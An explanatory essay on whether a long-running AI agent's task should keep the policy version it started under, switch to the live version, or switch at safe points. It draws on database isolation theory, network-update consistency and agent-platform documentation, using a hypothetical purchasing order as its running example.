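# Snapshot or live policy: which rules should govern an AI agent's task when the policy changes partway through

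## What it means for a policy to change during an agent's task

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching a database, editing a file, sending an email or paying an invoice. The agent's policy is the rules set by the organization that runs it, such as how much it may spend and whose approval it needs first. These rules may be in its written instructions or in software that can block an action. A policy version is one fixed, identifiable state of the rules. For example, a company might replace version 7 of its purchasing policy with version 8.

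Some agents work for hours or weeks, so a policy can change from version 7 to version 8 during a running task, meaning one that has started but not finished. By then, some of the task's steps are complete, and a few of those may be impossible to undo. The organization has to decide, or leave to its software's defaults, whether the rest of the task follows version 7, version 8, or version 7 until a chosen moment and version 8 after that. This decision would rarely matter if every task took only a minute, because nearly all tasks would finish under the version they started with.

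### The parts of an agent

Most agents run on a simple loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model assembles a prompt from the agent's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. The program sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that runs a command. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool request, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

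An agent's stored history is the growing record of its messages, tool requests and results. Codex sends the full history with every request and doesn't rely on the model's provider to remember the task in between, so a rule that entered the history on day one can still be in front of the model on day nine. Leaving early messages unchanged also saves computation, because the provider can reuse earlier work only where a new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. When the approval mode changes during a conversation, Codex therefore adds a message with the new permissions at the end and leaves the old permissions message in place, so the model reads both. Once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and a rule added during the task could lose detail.

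Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a model's request to use a tool is only a proposal, and the surrounding system still has to decide whether the action is authorized and stop it if it isn't. The software that blocks unauthorized actions is the enforcement point, such as a payment service that rejects any transfer without a recorded approval. An agent can have several enforcement points with gaps between them. In Codex, for example, the sandbox (a restricted area with limits on files and network access) covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and tools from outside servers must provide their own guardrails.

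### Where the rules sit, and when each of them changes

A rule like "orders above $25,000 need two approvals" can be stored in at least five places in such an agent, and is often stored in more than one.

The most obvious way for a policy to change is through an edit to the agent's instructions. *Managed Agents tutorial* (Nowicki, 2026) shows how this works in Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that hosts agents for other companies. Every update to an agent creates a new numbered version that nobody can alter afterwards. A session, which is one run of the agent, uses the latest version available when it starts unless a version number is specified. In the tutorial's example, an agent sorts support tickets, and adding one paragraph of routing rules reduces the number of correctly routed billing tickets from four out of five to two out of five. Going back to version 1 restores the old score.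 Five tickets are too few to measure the effect reliably, but the edit was the kind of quick, routine change a manager might make, and the service has no built-in approval step for it.

An outdated policy may also persist, less visibly, in documents the agent has retrieved. If an agent looks up the purchasing rule in the company handbook, the copy it fetched stays in its history even after the handbook page changes. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a cached result can outlast access to its source, and an outdated copy can just as easily outlast a correction. They also distinguish what a document can inform from what it can authorize, so a handbook page stating that one approval is enough isn't itself an approval.

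Tool descriptions can contain policy. A payment tool's description, for example, may limit its use to orders that a manager has approved. Outside suppliers run many of these tools, and Bolin notes that a tool server can change its list of tools during a conversation. When a server changes its descriptions, the agent may be able to do more without anyone deploying new code, so Surapani and colleagues want such a change to require a new approval. Zhou and Zhang describe a more serious case, in which a tool starts forwarding data to an outside service but keeps the same name and inputs. Nothing that the model reads has changed, yet the old permission may no longer cover what the tool does.

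Then there are the approval rules proper, which settle who must agree to what, and above which amount. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive action, and it can outlive the rule under which the person gave it. van Dongen and Guardiani (2026), in *Updating AI Agents safely in production*, list this among the dangers of updating an agent in the middle of its work: the agent may treat an approval given under one policy as an approval under another. (They write for Restate, a company whose software keeps each task on its starting version, so they have a product in the argument.)

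Credentials, the keys and tokens that let an agent into other systems, usually contain less detail than the policy behind them. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service can then check the credential correctly and still let a message go to Bob. A valid credential also doesn't show that an action is still authorized, since the user may have withdrawn the permission or another agent may have already spent the whole allowance.

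These five places don't have to change together. Anthropic documents the timing for Managed Agents. According to its *Session operations*, the configured instructions stay fixed for the session's lifetime, although on some models the operator can append further guidance. Tools and permission policies can change during a session, but only while the agent is idle, so an operator who wants to change them sooner has to interrupt the agent and wait. If a company replaces a key in the service's vault, running sessions pick up the new one "on their next call", according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. Each of these choices looks sensible on its own, but together they allow one task to run on instructions from Monday, permission rules from Wednesday and a key from Friday.

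The number of possible mixtures doubles with each place that holds a version of the policy. With five places that each hold either the old version or the new one, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and all five places agree in only two of them. The other 30 are policies that nobody wrote or approved. Many will be harmless, but two kinds deserve attention. If the instructions are still on version 7 and the payment software has moved to version 8, the agent may keep submitting a payment that the software refuses, because its instructions still allow it. If only the instructions have moved to version 8, the software doesn't enforce the new rule, so compliance depends entirely on the model following its instructions.

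### Three rules for a running task

In a hypothetical case, a company's purchasing agent handles a $40,000 order in 12 steps over 10 working days. When the agent starts, version 7 of the purchasing policy requires one approval for orders up to $50,000, and the agent obtains it. At step 6, the agent pays the supplier a non-refundable deposit of $8,000. Version 8 then comes into force and requires two approvals for anything above $25,000. The remaining $32,000 is due at step 11. Both the full order and the remaining payment exceed the new limit, so version 8 would require two approvals whichever amount the company counts.

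Under the snapshot rule, a task keeps the policy version it started with until it ends. Engineers call such a task pinned. The purchasing agent pays the $32,000 at step 11 on the single approval it already has. The research system *OpenLoopEvolve* (2026) works this way. In it, a language model rewrites the policy that steers an agent's working loop. That policy covers only method, so it is narrower than a company's rules. A new version that passes its tests takes effect only at a later task boundary, so every result can be traced to one version.

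Under the live rule, each action must comply with the policy version in force when the agent takes it. At step 11, the enforcement point holds the $32,000 until a second person approves it.

A third option is to switch at a safe point, when the task can change policy versions without leaving a step half done or misread. The purchasing agent finishes its current step, moves to version 8 before starting the next, and asks for the second approval several days before the payment is due.

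In this case the live rule and the safe-point rule lead to the same two signatures, but the agent finds out at different times that it needs the second one. The two rules would differ much more if version 8 arrived halfway through the payment itself. The outcome also depends on where the company puts its safe points. If the only one comes after step 11, the agent pays on one approval, as it would under the snapshot rule. Under any rule that requires a second approver, that person may refuse when $8,000 has already been spent, and the company would then have an order to unwind.

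### How run time decides whether any of this matters

How often a task meets a policy change depends on how long it runs. Suppose changes arrive independently of one another at an average rate λ. The chance that none arrives in a very short slice of time is 1 minus λ times the length of the slice, and multiplying these chances over all the slices in a run of length T gives e^(−λT). The chance that the task meets at least one change is what remains:

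P = 1 − e^(−λT)

For this calculation, we assume two policy changes every 30 days, so λ is about 0.067 per day. This rate covers all the places where policy is kept. If each changes on its own schedule, λ is the sum of their rates.

| Run time (calendar days) | Average number of changes | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 0.47 | 37% | 8% |
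| 14 | 0.93 | 61% | 24% |
| 21 | 1.4 | 75% | 41% |
| 30 | 2 | 86% | 59% |

A company whose agents finish within a day could reasonably treat a policy change during a task as a rare nuisance. The purchasing agent's task takes 10 working days, or two calendar weeks, so a change during it is more likely than not. Among three-week tasks, two in five go through at least two changes, and a pinned task may then finish two versions behind. Real changes probably aren't independent, since they tend to cluster after an audit or an incident. At the same average rate, clustering means that more tasks have no changes, while the others have several at once.

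Companies that build tools for AI agents say that some agents run for weeks, mostly because they spend long periods waiting. In *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, a tutorial from Google, Saboo and Dong (2026) describe an agent that handles a new employee's two-week onboarding. It sends a welcome packet, sleeps for days until the employee signs the documents, has another agent set up the accounts, and sleeps again until a laptop arrives. They also mention invoice disputes that stall for days and sales sequences that last over a month, and they say procurement approvals follow the same pattern. Van Dongen and Guardiani describe runs that can last weeks when people have to approve something, and weeks or months for a long procurement chain. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets programs of this kind suspend themselves for up to one year, including programs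 that coordinate agents or wait for a human decision. All of these accounts come from vendors describing what their products are for. They support the claim that such tasks exist and that customers want them, but they don't show what share of agents run this long.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organization METR, gives a well-known measure of how difficult a task each AI model can complete. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model would be expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR says this is not a measure of how long the model can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Time horizons are therefore not a better source for how long an agent's task will last. A person could do the actual work of the purchasing order in an afternoon, but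 the order takes two weeks because it has to wait for managers and suppliers to reply.

The T in the formula is therefore calendar time, including time spent waiting, which is when most changes will arrive. If an agent is asleep for nine-tenths of its run, on average nine in ten changes will arrive while it sleeps. In the onboarding tutorial, the instructions are in the application's code, and the program fills in the current step each time the agent wakes. If that code were updated while the agent slept, the agent would presumably wake with new instructions and a record of what it did before the update. The policy can also change between an agent's request for approval and the reply.

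## How databases handle rules and data that change during a transaction

Since the 1970s, database researchers have worked on a problem much like the purchasing agent's. A program reads some data, another program changes it, and the first program then acts on what it read. A company can store its policy as data, so the methods that handle this problem for data might also work for policies.

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as a single unit. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein et al., 1995) describes it as a set of actions that takes the database from one consistent state to another. A transaction either commits, which makes its writes permanent, or aborts, which undoes them. If a program crashes halfway through moving $40 between two bank accounts, the database aborts the transaction and the $40 returns to the first account.

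### Three isolation levels

Databases run many transactions at the same time, and the isolation level determines how far these can affect one another.

Under read committed, a transaction sees only data that other transactions have committed. It can still read the same item twice and get different values, because another transaction may commit a change between the two reads. Ports and Grittner (2012) note in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* that this is the default in PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database. Berenson and colleagues describe Oracle's version, in which each statement sees the newest data committed when it begins, as if the transaction's start time moved forward with each statement.

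Under snapshot isolation, a transaction sees all data as it stood when the transaction started, plus its own writes. When the transaction is ready to commit, the database checks whether any other transaction has changed the same items and committed since that start time. If so, the transaction that is trying to commit must abort, a rule Berenson and colleagues call first-committer-wins.

Serializability is the strictest of the three. Transactions may overlap, but the result must match what they would have produced if they had run one at a time, in some order. Ports and Grittner value this level because a transaction that behaves correctly alone will also behave correctly in any mix of transactions.

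The live rule resembles read committed, especially Oracle's version, with each of the agent's actions corresponding to a statement. The snapshot rule resembles snapshot isolation, which prevents an error that read committed permits and that Berenson and colleagues call read skew. Suppose version 8 changes both the approval limit and the list of approvers. An agent that reads the limit before the change and the list after it will combine the old limit with the new approvers, which neither version allows.

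### Write skew, step by step

Snapshot isolation has a weakness called write skew. In Ports and Grittner's example, a hospital requires at least one doctor to be on call. Alice and Bob are both on call, and both want to leave. Each runs a transaction that counts the doctors on call and removes one only if there are at least two.

| Step | Alice's transaction | Bob's transaction | Doctors on call after this step |
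|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts two doctors | | 2 |
| 2 | | Counts two doctors | 2 |
| 3 | Removes Alice and commits | | 1 |
| 4 | | Removes Bob and commits | 0 |

If the transactions had run one after the other, the second would have counted one doctor and stopped. Under snapshot isolation, Bob's transaction still sees the count from when it started. First-committer-wins doesn't prevent this, because the transactions changed different rows, Alice's hers and Bob's his. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which the first transaction reads x and writes y while the second reads y and writes x.

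Berenson and colleagues describe a rule that a set of job tasks may total at most eight hours. If the total is seven and two transactions each add a one-hour task without seeing the other's, the total becomes nine. Two purchasing agents could exceed a department's spending cap in the same way, even though each complied with the policy. Pinning both agents to the same policy version wouldn't prevent this, since the policy never changed.

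PostgreSQL's serializable level runs transactions on snapshots and aborts a transaction when it detects a dangerous pattern of reads and writes. In Ports and Grittner's benchmarks, this reduced performance by less than 7% compared with plain snapshot isolation. Some newer systems still rely on customers to prevent write skew. AWS's Aurora DSQL offers only snapshot isolation, and according to *Aurora DSQL* (2026), customers avoid write skew with tools such as data layouts that force conflicting transactions to write to the same row.

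### When finishing under the old policy is an error

A pinned task can be correct even if it acts on out-of-date information. Serializability is a more exact test, which requires the transactions to be equivalent to running them one at a time in some order. In a graph with a point for each transaction, an arrow from A to B means that A must come before B in any such order. Ports and Grittner list three reasons for an arrow: B read something that A wrote, B overwrote something that A wrote, or A read the old value of something that B then changed. If the arrows form a loop, no such order exists.

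In the simplest case, the purchasing agent reads version 7 of the policy, the company installs version 8, and the agent then pays the remaining $32,000 on one approval. If we treat the whole order as one transaction, the only arrow runs from the order to the policy change, because the order read the value that the change replaced. The result is the same as if the order had finished before the change, so finishing under the old version is not in itself an anomaly.

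Strict serializability leads to the same result. It also requires transaction A to come before transaction B if A ended before B began in real time. The order and the policy change overlap, so either may come first.

An error becomes possible once the pinned task reads data from a task that obeyed the new version. Suppose the purchasing agent must check the department's budget just before it pays, and the budget has only $10,000 left. After version 8 comes into force, a separate review cancels another order that lacks a second approval and returns its $30,000 to the budget. The pinned agent now finds $40,000 there and pays the supplier $32,000 on one approval. The arrows are as follows:

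| Arrow | Reason |
|---|---|
| Order → policy change | The order read version 7, which the change replaced |
| Policy change → budget review | The review read version 8 |
| Budget review → order | The order read the balance that the review wrote |

Together they form a loop:

**order → policy change → budget review → order**

If the whole order had run before the change, the budget would have been too small, and if it had all run after the review, the agent would have needed a second approval. The payment goes through only because the agent followed the old approval rule but spent money that the new rule released.

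Full snapshot isolation would have prevented this loop, because the agent would also have seen the budget as it stood on the first day. A pinned agent usually keeps only its policy fixed and reads everything else live, so it is a hybrid of two isolation levels and has less protection than the word "snapshot" suggests.

Another kind of loop is possible even with a complete snapshot. In a second example from Ports and Grittner, a shop tags each receipt with the current batch number. One transaction reads the number to add a receipt, another closes the batch by raising the number, and a third reports the closed batch's total. The first transaction then adds its receipt to the batch the report has already totalled. Without the report, the other two transactions would have a valid order, so a read-only transaction can create an anomaly in an otherwise acceptable history. The batch number works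 much like a policy version. If an auditor lists all payments made under version 7 on the day version 8 arrives, an agent pinned to version 7 can add another payment the following week. For a complete list, the auditor would have to wait until every task pinned to version 7 had finished.

Google's authorization system for services such as Drive and YouTube deals with a related problem, the risk of applying old permissions to new content. According to *Zanzibar*, the system's decisions respect the causal order of users' actions as access lists and content change. For example, if a manager removes someone from a shared folder and then adds a confidential file, the system shouldn't use the earlier access list to decide who can open that file.

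Whoever sets a new policy's effective date decides whether it binds running tasks at once, and nothing in this theory requires it to. A company may have a good reason to apply the policy immediately, such as a fraud it discovered this morning, or it could exempt orders already under way. A database could enforce either decision.

### Databases that store policy as data

Once policy is stored as data with a version number, a database can check it before a transaction commits. *Enforcing Policy and Data Consistency of Cloud Transactions* (Iskander, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2011) studies this for companies that copy their policy to many servers, so updates reach some later than others. In its example, a sales representative called Bob proves his job, region and location to a customer database, which gives him a credential to read more data. His company then moves him to another region and changes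 its policy. The inventory database hasn't received the new policy, so it accepts the credential and lets Bob in under the old one, based on a region he no longer works in.

They define two levels of agreement between servers. View consistency requires all the servers in a transaction to use the same policy version, even if a newer one exists elsewhere. Global consistency requires them all to use the latest version. For an agent, view consistency would rule out mixing Monday's instructions with Wednesday's permissions, but it would still allow a task to stay pinned to an older policy version.

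They define a proof of authorization as a server's check that the user's credentials satisfy the policy at a given time, and they propose four schedules for these proofs. The last column below applies their formulas for view consistency to a transaction with 12 queries, the same as the number of steps in the purchasing order.

| Kind of proof | When servers check | Response to a newer version | Most proofs for 12 queries |
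|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | Only at commit | Outdated servers update and check again | 23 |
| Punctual | At each query and again at commit | Outdated servers update at commit and check again | 35 |
| Incremental punctual | At each query, using the same version as earlier servers | The transaction aborts | 12 |
| Continuous | At each query, repeating all earlier proofs | Earlier servers update and check again | 78 |

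Databases that span several servers normally use two-phase commit, in which a coordinator asks every server whether it can commit and then announces the decision. Iskander and colleagues add the policy to this vote and call the result Two-Phase Validation Commit:

1. The coordinator asks every server to prepare.
2. Each server replies with whether its data constraints hold, whether its proofs of authorization succeed, and which policy versions it used.
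3. If any data constraint fails, the coordinator aborts the transaction.
4. If some servers used an older policy version, the coordinator tells them to update and repeat their proofs.
5. Once the versions match, the coordinator commits if every proof succeeds and aborts if any fails.

Under view consistency, this takes at most two rounds of voting. Under global consistency, the coordinator gets the latest policy version from a master server. If it does this in every round and the policy keeps changing, the voting could in theory go on forever.

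The paper's advice on choosing a schedule depends on the transaction's length. Deferred or punctual proofs suit transactions shorter than the average interval between policy updates, and the other two schedules suit longer ones. The 14-day purchasing order would count as short because the assumed interval is 15 days, yet it has a 61% chance of meeting a policy change.

*Balancing Performance, Accuracy, and Precision for Secure Cloud Transactions* (Iskander, Trainor and colleagues, 2014), a later study, compared the schedules' speed in simulations with 1,000 transactions for each combination of settings. Deferred proofs were fastest, and adding the policy to the vote took almost no extra time. Incremental punctual proofs were slowest, despite needing the fewest checks, because each policy update forced the transaction to abort and run again. The simulations assumed that every user was authorized,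 so they measured how much each schedule slows transactions but didn't test how much harm it prevents.

*Sintr* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes a policy change a transaction in its own right. The system protects shared databases against malicious clients, meaning programs that submit false or incorrect transactions. A policy in Sintr sets how many other clients must re-run a transaction and endorse its result before the transaction can change a given item. This is narrower than a company's purchasing policy, but close to a rule about how many people must approve an order.

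When a transaction writes to an item, Sintr automatically records that the transaction also read the item's policy. At commit, Sintr aborts the transaction if a newer policy's timestamp falls between the timestamp of the policy version the transaction read and the transaction's own. Sintr also aborts a policy change if its timestamp would place it before a committed transaction that relied on the old version, so the change can't retroactively invalidate that transaction.

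Li and colleagues tested this with 20 clients by raising the requirement from one endorsement to five while transactions were running. The change committed in under 5 milliseconds, each client lost at most one transaction in progress, and processing never stopped. Sintr also requires each transaction to satisfy the latest policy available at its commit timestamp. Its designers added this rule so that new policies would take effect immediately and clients could not commit under obsolete ones. Serializability alone would accept some of the transactions that this rule rejects.

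An agent complicates these checks because it usually does its reading and reasoning before the database transaction begins. It may review the policy and a supplier's certificate on Monday, then submit a single payment on Friday. The database receives only the payment. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that a fully serializable database can accept such a payment after the policy, the certificate or the approval behind it has changed.

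They propose two guarantees. The stricter one allows an action only if, at some moment, everything the model was shown is still unchanged, and it protects those inputs from change until the action is permanent. The weaker one allows the inputs to change, provided the action passes a fresh check against current data and policy. After version 8, the strict guarantee would block the $32,000 payment because the policy had changed since the agent read it. The weaker one would also block it, because the second approval was missing, but would allow it if version 8 had changed only the travel rules. Checking at commit is an old technique. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) also separates checking whether anything has changed from checking whether the action is still permissible.

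He and Yu's prototype stopped every error they introduced in 28 test cases and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit. They designed both the prototype and the tests, and the guarantee depends on trusted software recording every input that reaches the model. The check can't cover a rule that an agent picks up by another route, such as an unrecorded document.

### Where the comparison with databases fails

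Sintr's clients lose little by aborting because their transactions are short and they can try again. The purchasing order takes 14 days and has only a 39% chance of avoiding a policy change. If the company checked the version at the end and restarted the order after every change, it would need an average of 1/0.39, or about 2.5, attempts. The order would take 36 days on average, and the agent would often pay the $8,000 deposit two or three times. A 30-day task would average more than seven attempts and take over seven months. Berenson and colleagues had a similar concern about data in 1995, when they doubted that snapshot isolation suited long updates competing with many short ones.

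Databases can also use locks, which make other transactions wait. Under the standard locking method for serializability, a transaction that has read an item keeps others from changing it until the transaction ends. If the purchasing agent locked the policy this way when it read version 7 on the first day, the company could not install version 8 for two weeks. Few security teams would accept that, especially if the new version closed a loophole that agents were already using.

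The larger difference is that a database can keep a transaction's effects to itself until it commits. Iskander and colleagues assume in their 2011 paper that no data goes out to users before then. But an agent shows data to a model at every step, and often to people and other companies. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted support tickets under a form of snapshot isolation that checked an operation only if it wrote something. In three of 100 sessions, one agent read the first version of a ticket and handed the case on before another agent corrected the ticket. The handover wrote nothing to the shared data, so the system didn't check it. If an agent read an old policy and then sent an email, the email could go unchecked for the same reason.

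Aborting a transaction doesn't automatically correct what the agent believes, either. He and Yu give the example of an agent that records "order placed" before the database has confirmed the order. If the transaction then aborts, the database has no order, but the agent may continue as though it did. They propose that the agent wait for a receipt before adopting the belief. This works for database writes, but an email to a supplier can't be rolled back. The agent can send a correction or cancel the order for a fee, but the supplier has already read the first message and may have begun making the goods.

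## The case for finishing under the starting policy

An agent chooses its later steps by reading the record of its earlier ones. Supporters of the snapshot rule argue that the model can read this record correctly only with the instructions and tool descriptions in force when the agent made it. Van Dongen and Guardiani make this argument for Restate, using an example in which a new tool description lets a suspicious payment through.

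### How a score of 8 changes its meaning

In their example, a fraud-detection agent has a tool that gives each transaction a risk score. According to the tool's description, scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score is more suspicious.

1. The agent checks a transaction, and the tool returns 8.
2. Before the agent passes this result to the model, the company deploys a new version of the agent. The new tool takes more signals into account and scores from 0 to 100.
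3. The agent resumes, loads its stored history, and sends the model the old score together with the new description.
4. The model takes the score as 8 out of 100, which is nearly clean, and tells the agent to let the transaction through.

Nobody rescored the transaction, so a score that was 80% of the way up the old scale is now only 8% of the way up the new one. The old version would have treated the transaction as highly suspicious, and the new one presumably would have too if it had done the scoring. The mismatch doesn't cause a crash, and the decision looks plausible to anyone who checks it later.

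Van Dongen and Guardiani compare the agent's code to a manual that the model uses to interpret its history. The history is stored separately in a database, so a company can change one without the other. A change to the prompt or to the format of a tool's results can then cause the model to misinterpret its history. If the company removes a tool, the model may ignore old calls to it or invent an explanation for them.

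They also reject two common remedies. One is to add branches to the code, so that tasks started under version 7 follow one path and those started under version 8 follow another. This works when a program has fixed decision points, but an agent writes its own next step each time. The other is to keep tasks short. Even if every pass through the agent's loop were a separate task, the next pass would still have to read the same history.

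The example is hypothetical and comes with no figures on how often such errors happen. The tool could also have prevented this error more simply by returning "8 out of 10" instead of "8". But that approach requires a developer to foresee each ambiguity, while a pin also covers the ones nobody thought of.

### Immutable deployments and pinned executions

Van Dongen and Guardiani propose two rules. Under the first, immutable deployments, every release is a complete copy of the agent, including its code, prompts, tool definitions, guardrails and model configuration, and it never changes. The company installs a new release beside the old one instead of overwriting it. The second, pinned executions, applies the snapshot rule to releases, so only new tasks go to the latest one.

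Restate's software needs the old code for another reason. It provides durable execution by writing the result of each step to a journal. After a crash or a long wait, the program reruns from the beginning, using the recorded results until it reaches the point where it stopped. Restate's *Solving durable execution’s immutability problem* gives the example of a developer who adds a discount check to the start of a checkout program. If an order has already passed that point, its journal has no entry for the check, so the order fails.

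Van Dongen and Guardiani count this failure as a safeguard because an operator can see it and act. But it probably wouldn't catch the fraud error, because the new fraud agent takes the same steps in the same order, so the journal would still match the code.

Temporal, which also makes software for long-running programs, calls these programs workflows and offers a similar pin. According to Temporal's *Worker Versioning*, developers can mark each type of workflow as Pinned, which keeps it on one version of the code until it ends, or Auto-Upgrade, which moves it to new versions as they arrive. Hoskins (2025), in *Announcing Worker Versioning Public Preview*, says pinning lets developers change their code without thinking about the workflows already running. Like Restate, Temporal sells what it recommends, so independent evidence on how often unpinned tasks go wrong would be useful.

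Temporal's detailed advice is more cautious than the announcement. Temporal recommends pinning workflows that finish before the next release, such as order processing that takes minutes, and using Auto-Upgrade for most workflows that span several releases. For an AI agent that runs for weeks, it recommends pinning but letting the agent upgrade when it hands its work to a fresh run of itself. Temporal therefore recommends pinning a task from start to finish mainly when a change during the task is unlikely.

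### Why a mixture can be worse than either version

Research on computer networks offers a more general argument for pinning. *Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) studies how to change the rules on a network's switches while data is moving through them. In the paper's example, an entry switch sends traffic to one of three filters. The network must block SSH, a method of logging in to other computers, for unknown machines and guests, and let all other traffic through. The operator wants to spread the blocking work over two filters.

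| | Old configuration | New configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown machines go to | Filter 1 | Filter 1 |
| Guests go to | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
| Students go to | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
| Faculty go to | Filter 3 | Filter 3 |
| Filters that block SSH | 1 | 1 and 2 |

Both configurations are correct. But if the operator updates the entry switch first, guest traffic goes to filter 2 while that filter still allows everything, including SSH. If the operator updates filter 2 first, it blocks SSH traffic from students who are allowed to use it. This change has a safe order of updates, but Reitblatt and colleagues note that some changes have no safe order.

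Updating every switch at the same instant doesn't solve the problem either. A packet, the small unit in which data travels, may already have passed the entry switch under the old configuration and would then reach a filter under the new one. Similarly, if a company installed version 8 in an agent's instructions, approval software and tools at the same moment, a task already running would still have started under version 7 and would finish under version 8.

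The solution is to label each packet with the version of the rules it should follow. The operator first installs the new rules inside the network, where they apply only to packets labeled with the new version number. The entry switch then starts labeling incoming packets with that number. Packets with the old label follow the old rules until they leave, so each packet follows only one set of rules. Reitblatt and colleagues call this per-packet consistency. They also define a stronger form for whole connections, which is closer to an agent's task because a connection consists of many related packets.

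"Abstractions for Network Update" proves that if a property of a packet's path holds under both the old and new network configurations, it also holds during an update that handles each packet entirely under one of them. An operator therefore has to check only two configurations, instead of every state in between. If a company keeps policy in five places, fixing all five for the length of a task would similarly reduce the 32 possible combinations of old and new rules to the two that somebody wrote.

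The theorem doesn't cover a property that only the new configuration has. "Every payment above $25,000 has two approvals" is true under version 8 but not version 7, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an order pinned to version 7 will comply. If the company wrote version 8 because version 7 was unsafe, a task pinned to version 7 stays unsafe until it finishes. The theorem also excludes relations between packets. Similarly, pinning can't stop two agents from jointly exceeding a spending cap.

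The purchasing order also needs the old rules for much longer: two weeks, compared with the fraction of a second a packet normally takes to cross a network. Even for packets, it can be hard to tell when the old rules are no longer needed. Sukapuram and Barua (2023), in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates*, point out that the basic method doesn't specify how to detect when the last old packet has left, and therefore when to delete the old rules.

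### Tracing a result to one version

Keeping a task on its starting policy also makes it easier to find out which version produced a good or bad result. In *OpenLoopEvolve*, the policy is a control strategy with eight parts, covering how the agent observes, plans, remembers, acts, checks its work, recovers from failure, stops and manages its budget. The system compares finished tasks to decide which part to change. If a new version performs worse than the old one, the system returns to the old one and sets aside the task records that triggered the return. If a task switched versions partway through, its result would be poor evidence about either version.

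The system was tested on a simulated year of running a business. Agents whose policy changed during the year finished with $878,602 on average, against $365,976 for agents that kept their initial policy throughout. Each average comes from only three runs. No group changed its policy in the middle of a task, so the experiment supports improving a policy over time but doesn't test whether it is better to wait for a task to end before changing the policy.

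The argument about attribution also applies to a company's rules. To find out whether version 8 makes deliveries late, managers need to compare orders that ran entirely under version 7 with orders that ran entirely under version 8. But delaying a rule change can do more harm than delaying a change to an agent's planning method, which may only make one more task somewhat less efficient. An agent that still uses last week's approval limit may pay a fraudulent invoice.

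Tyrum's *Policy enforcement model* describes a system for running agents that pins the rules themselves. For each turn of an agent's work, the system stores the policy version in force when the turn began and a hash of that policy's exact content. The software that carries out an action must enforce the same version as the check that queued it. The stated purpose is to keep replays, audits and investigations coherent after the live policy changes.

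An auditor could reconstruct each decision under the live rule too, if the record of every action included the policy version behind it. Pinning the policy is more useful for comparing the results of whole tasks, because each result then comes from a single version.

### What a pin has to cover

A pin fails if part of the task moves to another version unnoticed. Van Dongen and Guardiani therefore apply their pin to every retry after a failure, every resumption after a pause, and every callback (an outside message that wakes the task). If the purchasing agent asks a manager for approval on day two and the manager replies on day nine, the reply has to reach the version that sent the request.

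The old version must also remain available at an address that always leads to it. Temporal tells customers who run workflows on AWS Lambda, which runs code on demand, to use an address that includes the version number. Otherwise, a pinned workflow may not stay on the code it started with.

Delegated subtasks are easy to overlook. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a second agent to assess the supplier, and the second agent starts on version 8. If version 8 changed the rating scale, the first agent will interpret the new rating using the old description, which is the fraud error in reverse. In an older form of Temporal's feature, a subtask sent to a different queue from its parent's had no assigned version, so it could run on the latest version while the parent stayed pinned.

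Other parts may remain live by design. AWS's Step Functions fixes the sequence of steps for each run, but the code those steps call can change, as Restate explains. Snowflake, a data company that also hosts agents, makes saved agent versions immutable, so users of a named version don't receive later edits. It still checks the user's permission to use the agent's tools, either when the run starts or when the agent calls the tool. A company also can't pin a tool that an outside supplier changes, or a hosted model that its provider withdraws.

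A narrower pin would freeze only what the model needs to interpret its history, while permissions would follow the live policy. Restate's argument supports pinning that material more strongly than it supports pinning everything. The model relies on a risk score's description to interpret the score, but payment software can simply count approvals. After version 8 arrives, the software would find one of the two required approvals and request another. This works only if the record shows who approved what, and under which rule. If it contains only the word "approved", the new software can't determine those details, and the danger that van Dongen and Guardiani describe returns.

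### When a pinned task needs a correction

A pinned task doesn't receive corrections to the policy. Suppose the company starts one purchasing order every working day, and each takes 10 working days. When version 8 arrives, about ten orders are running under version 7, and the last will finish two weeks later. If the company introduced the second approval because of a fraud, all of those orders can still go through with only one approval.

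Restate's engineers described this problem two years before they recommended pins for agents. In *Code that sleeps for a month*, Kleeman (2024) considers a program that waits a month after a customer signs up and then sends an email. If a developer adds a check before the wait, the check won't fully take effect for a month, because the old version must finish its existing requests. Urgent security patches become very hard to apply, since the developer must add them to every old version that might still run. Restate accepted at the time that some code would become too old to run and that companies would need a cutoff. Platformatic, another software company, has a similar objection to making pinning the default.

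Kleeman's solution was to keep each run short and put the long wait between runs, so that only a small message has to carry over through the change. This works for a reminder email, but van Dongen and Guardiani reject short tasks as a solution for agents, because an agent's whole history has to carry over. The company's earlier remedy for late corrections therefore doesn't suit the long-running agents for which it now recommends pins.

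A newer defense of pinning a task to its starting policy is that operators can override the pin. Van Dongen and Guardiani say an operator can move a task to a newer version, or cancel and restart it, in three cases: a serious bug is causing wrong decisions, the task is waiting for a reply that will never come, or the company is shutting down the infrastructure behind an old version. They want each override to be deliberate and recorded, and they still consider pinning the right default.

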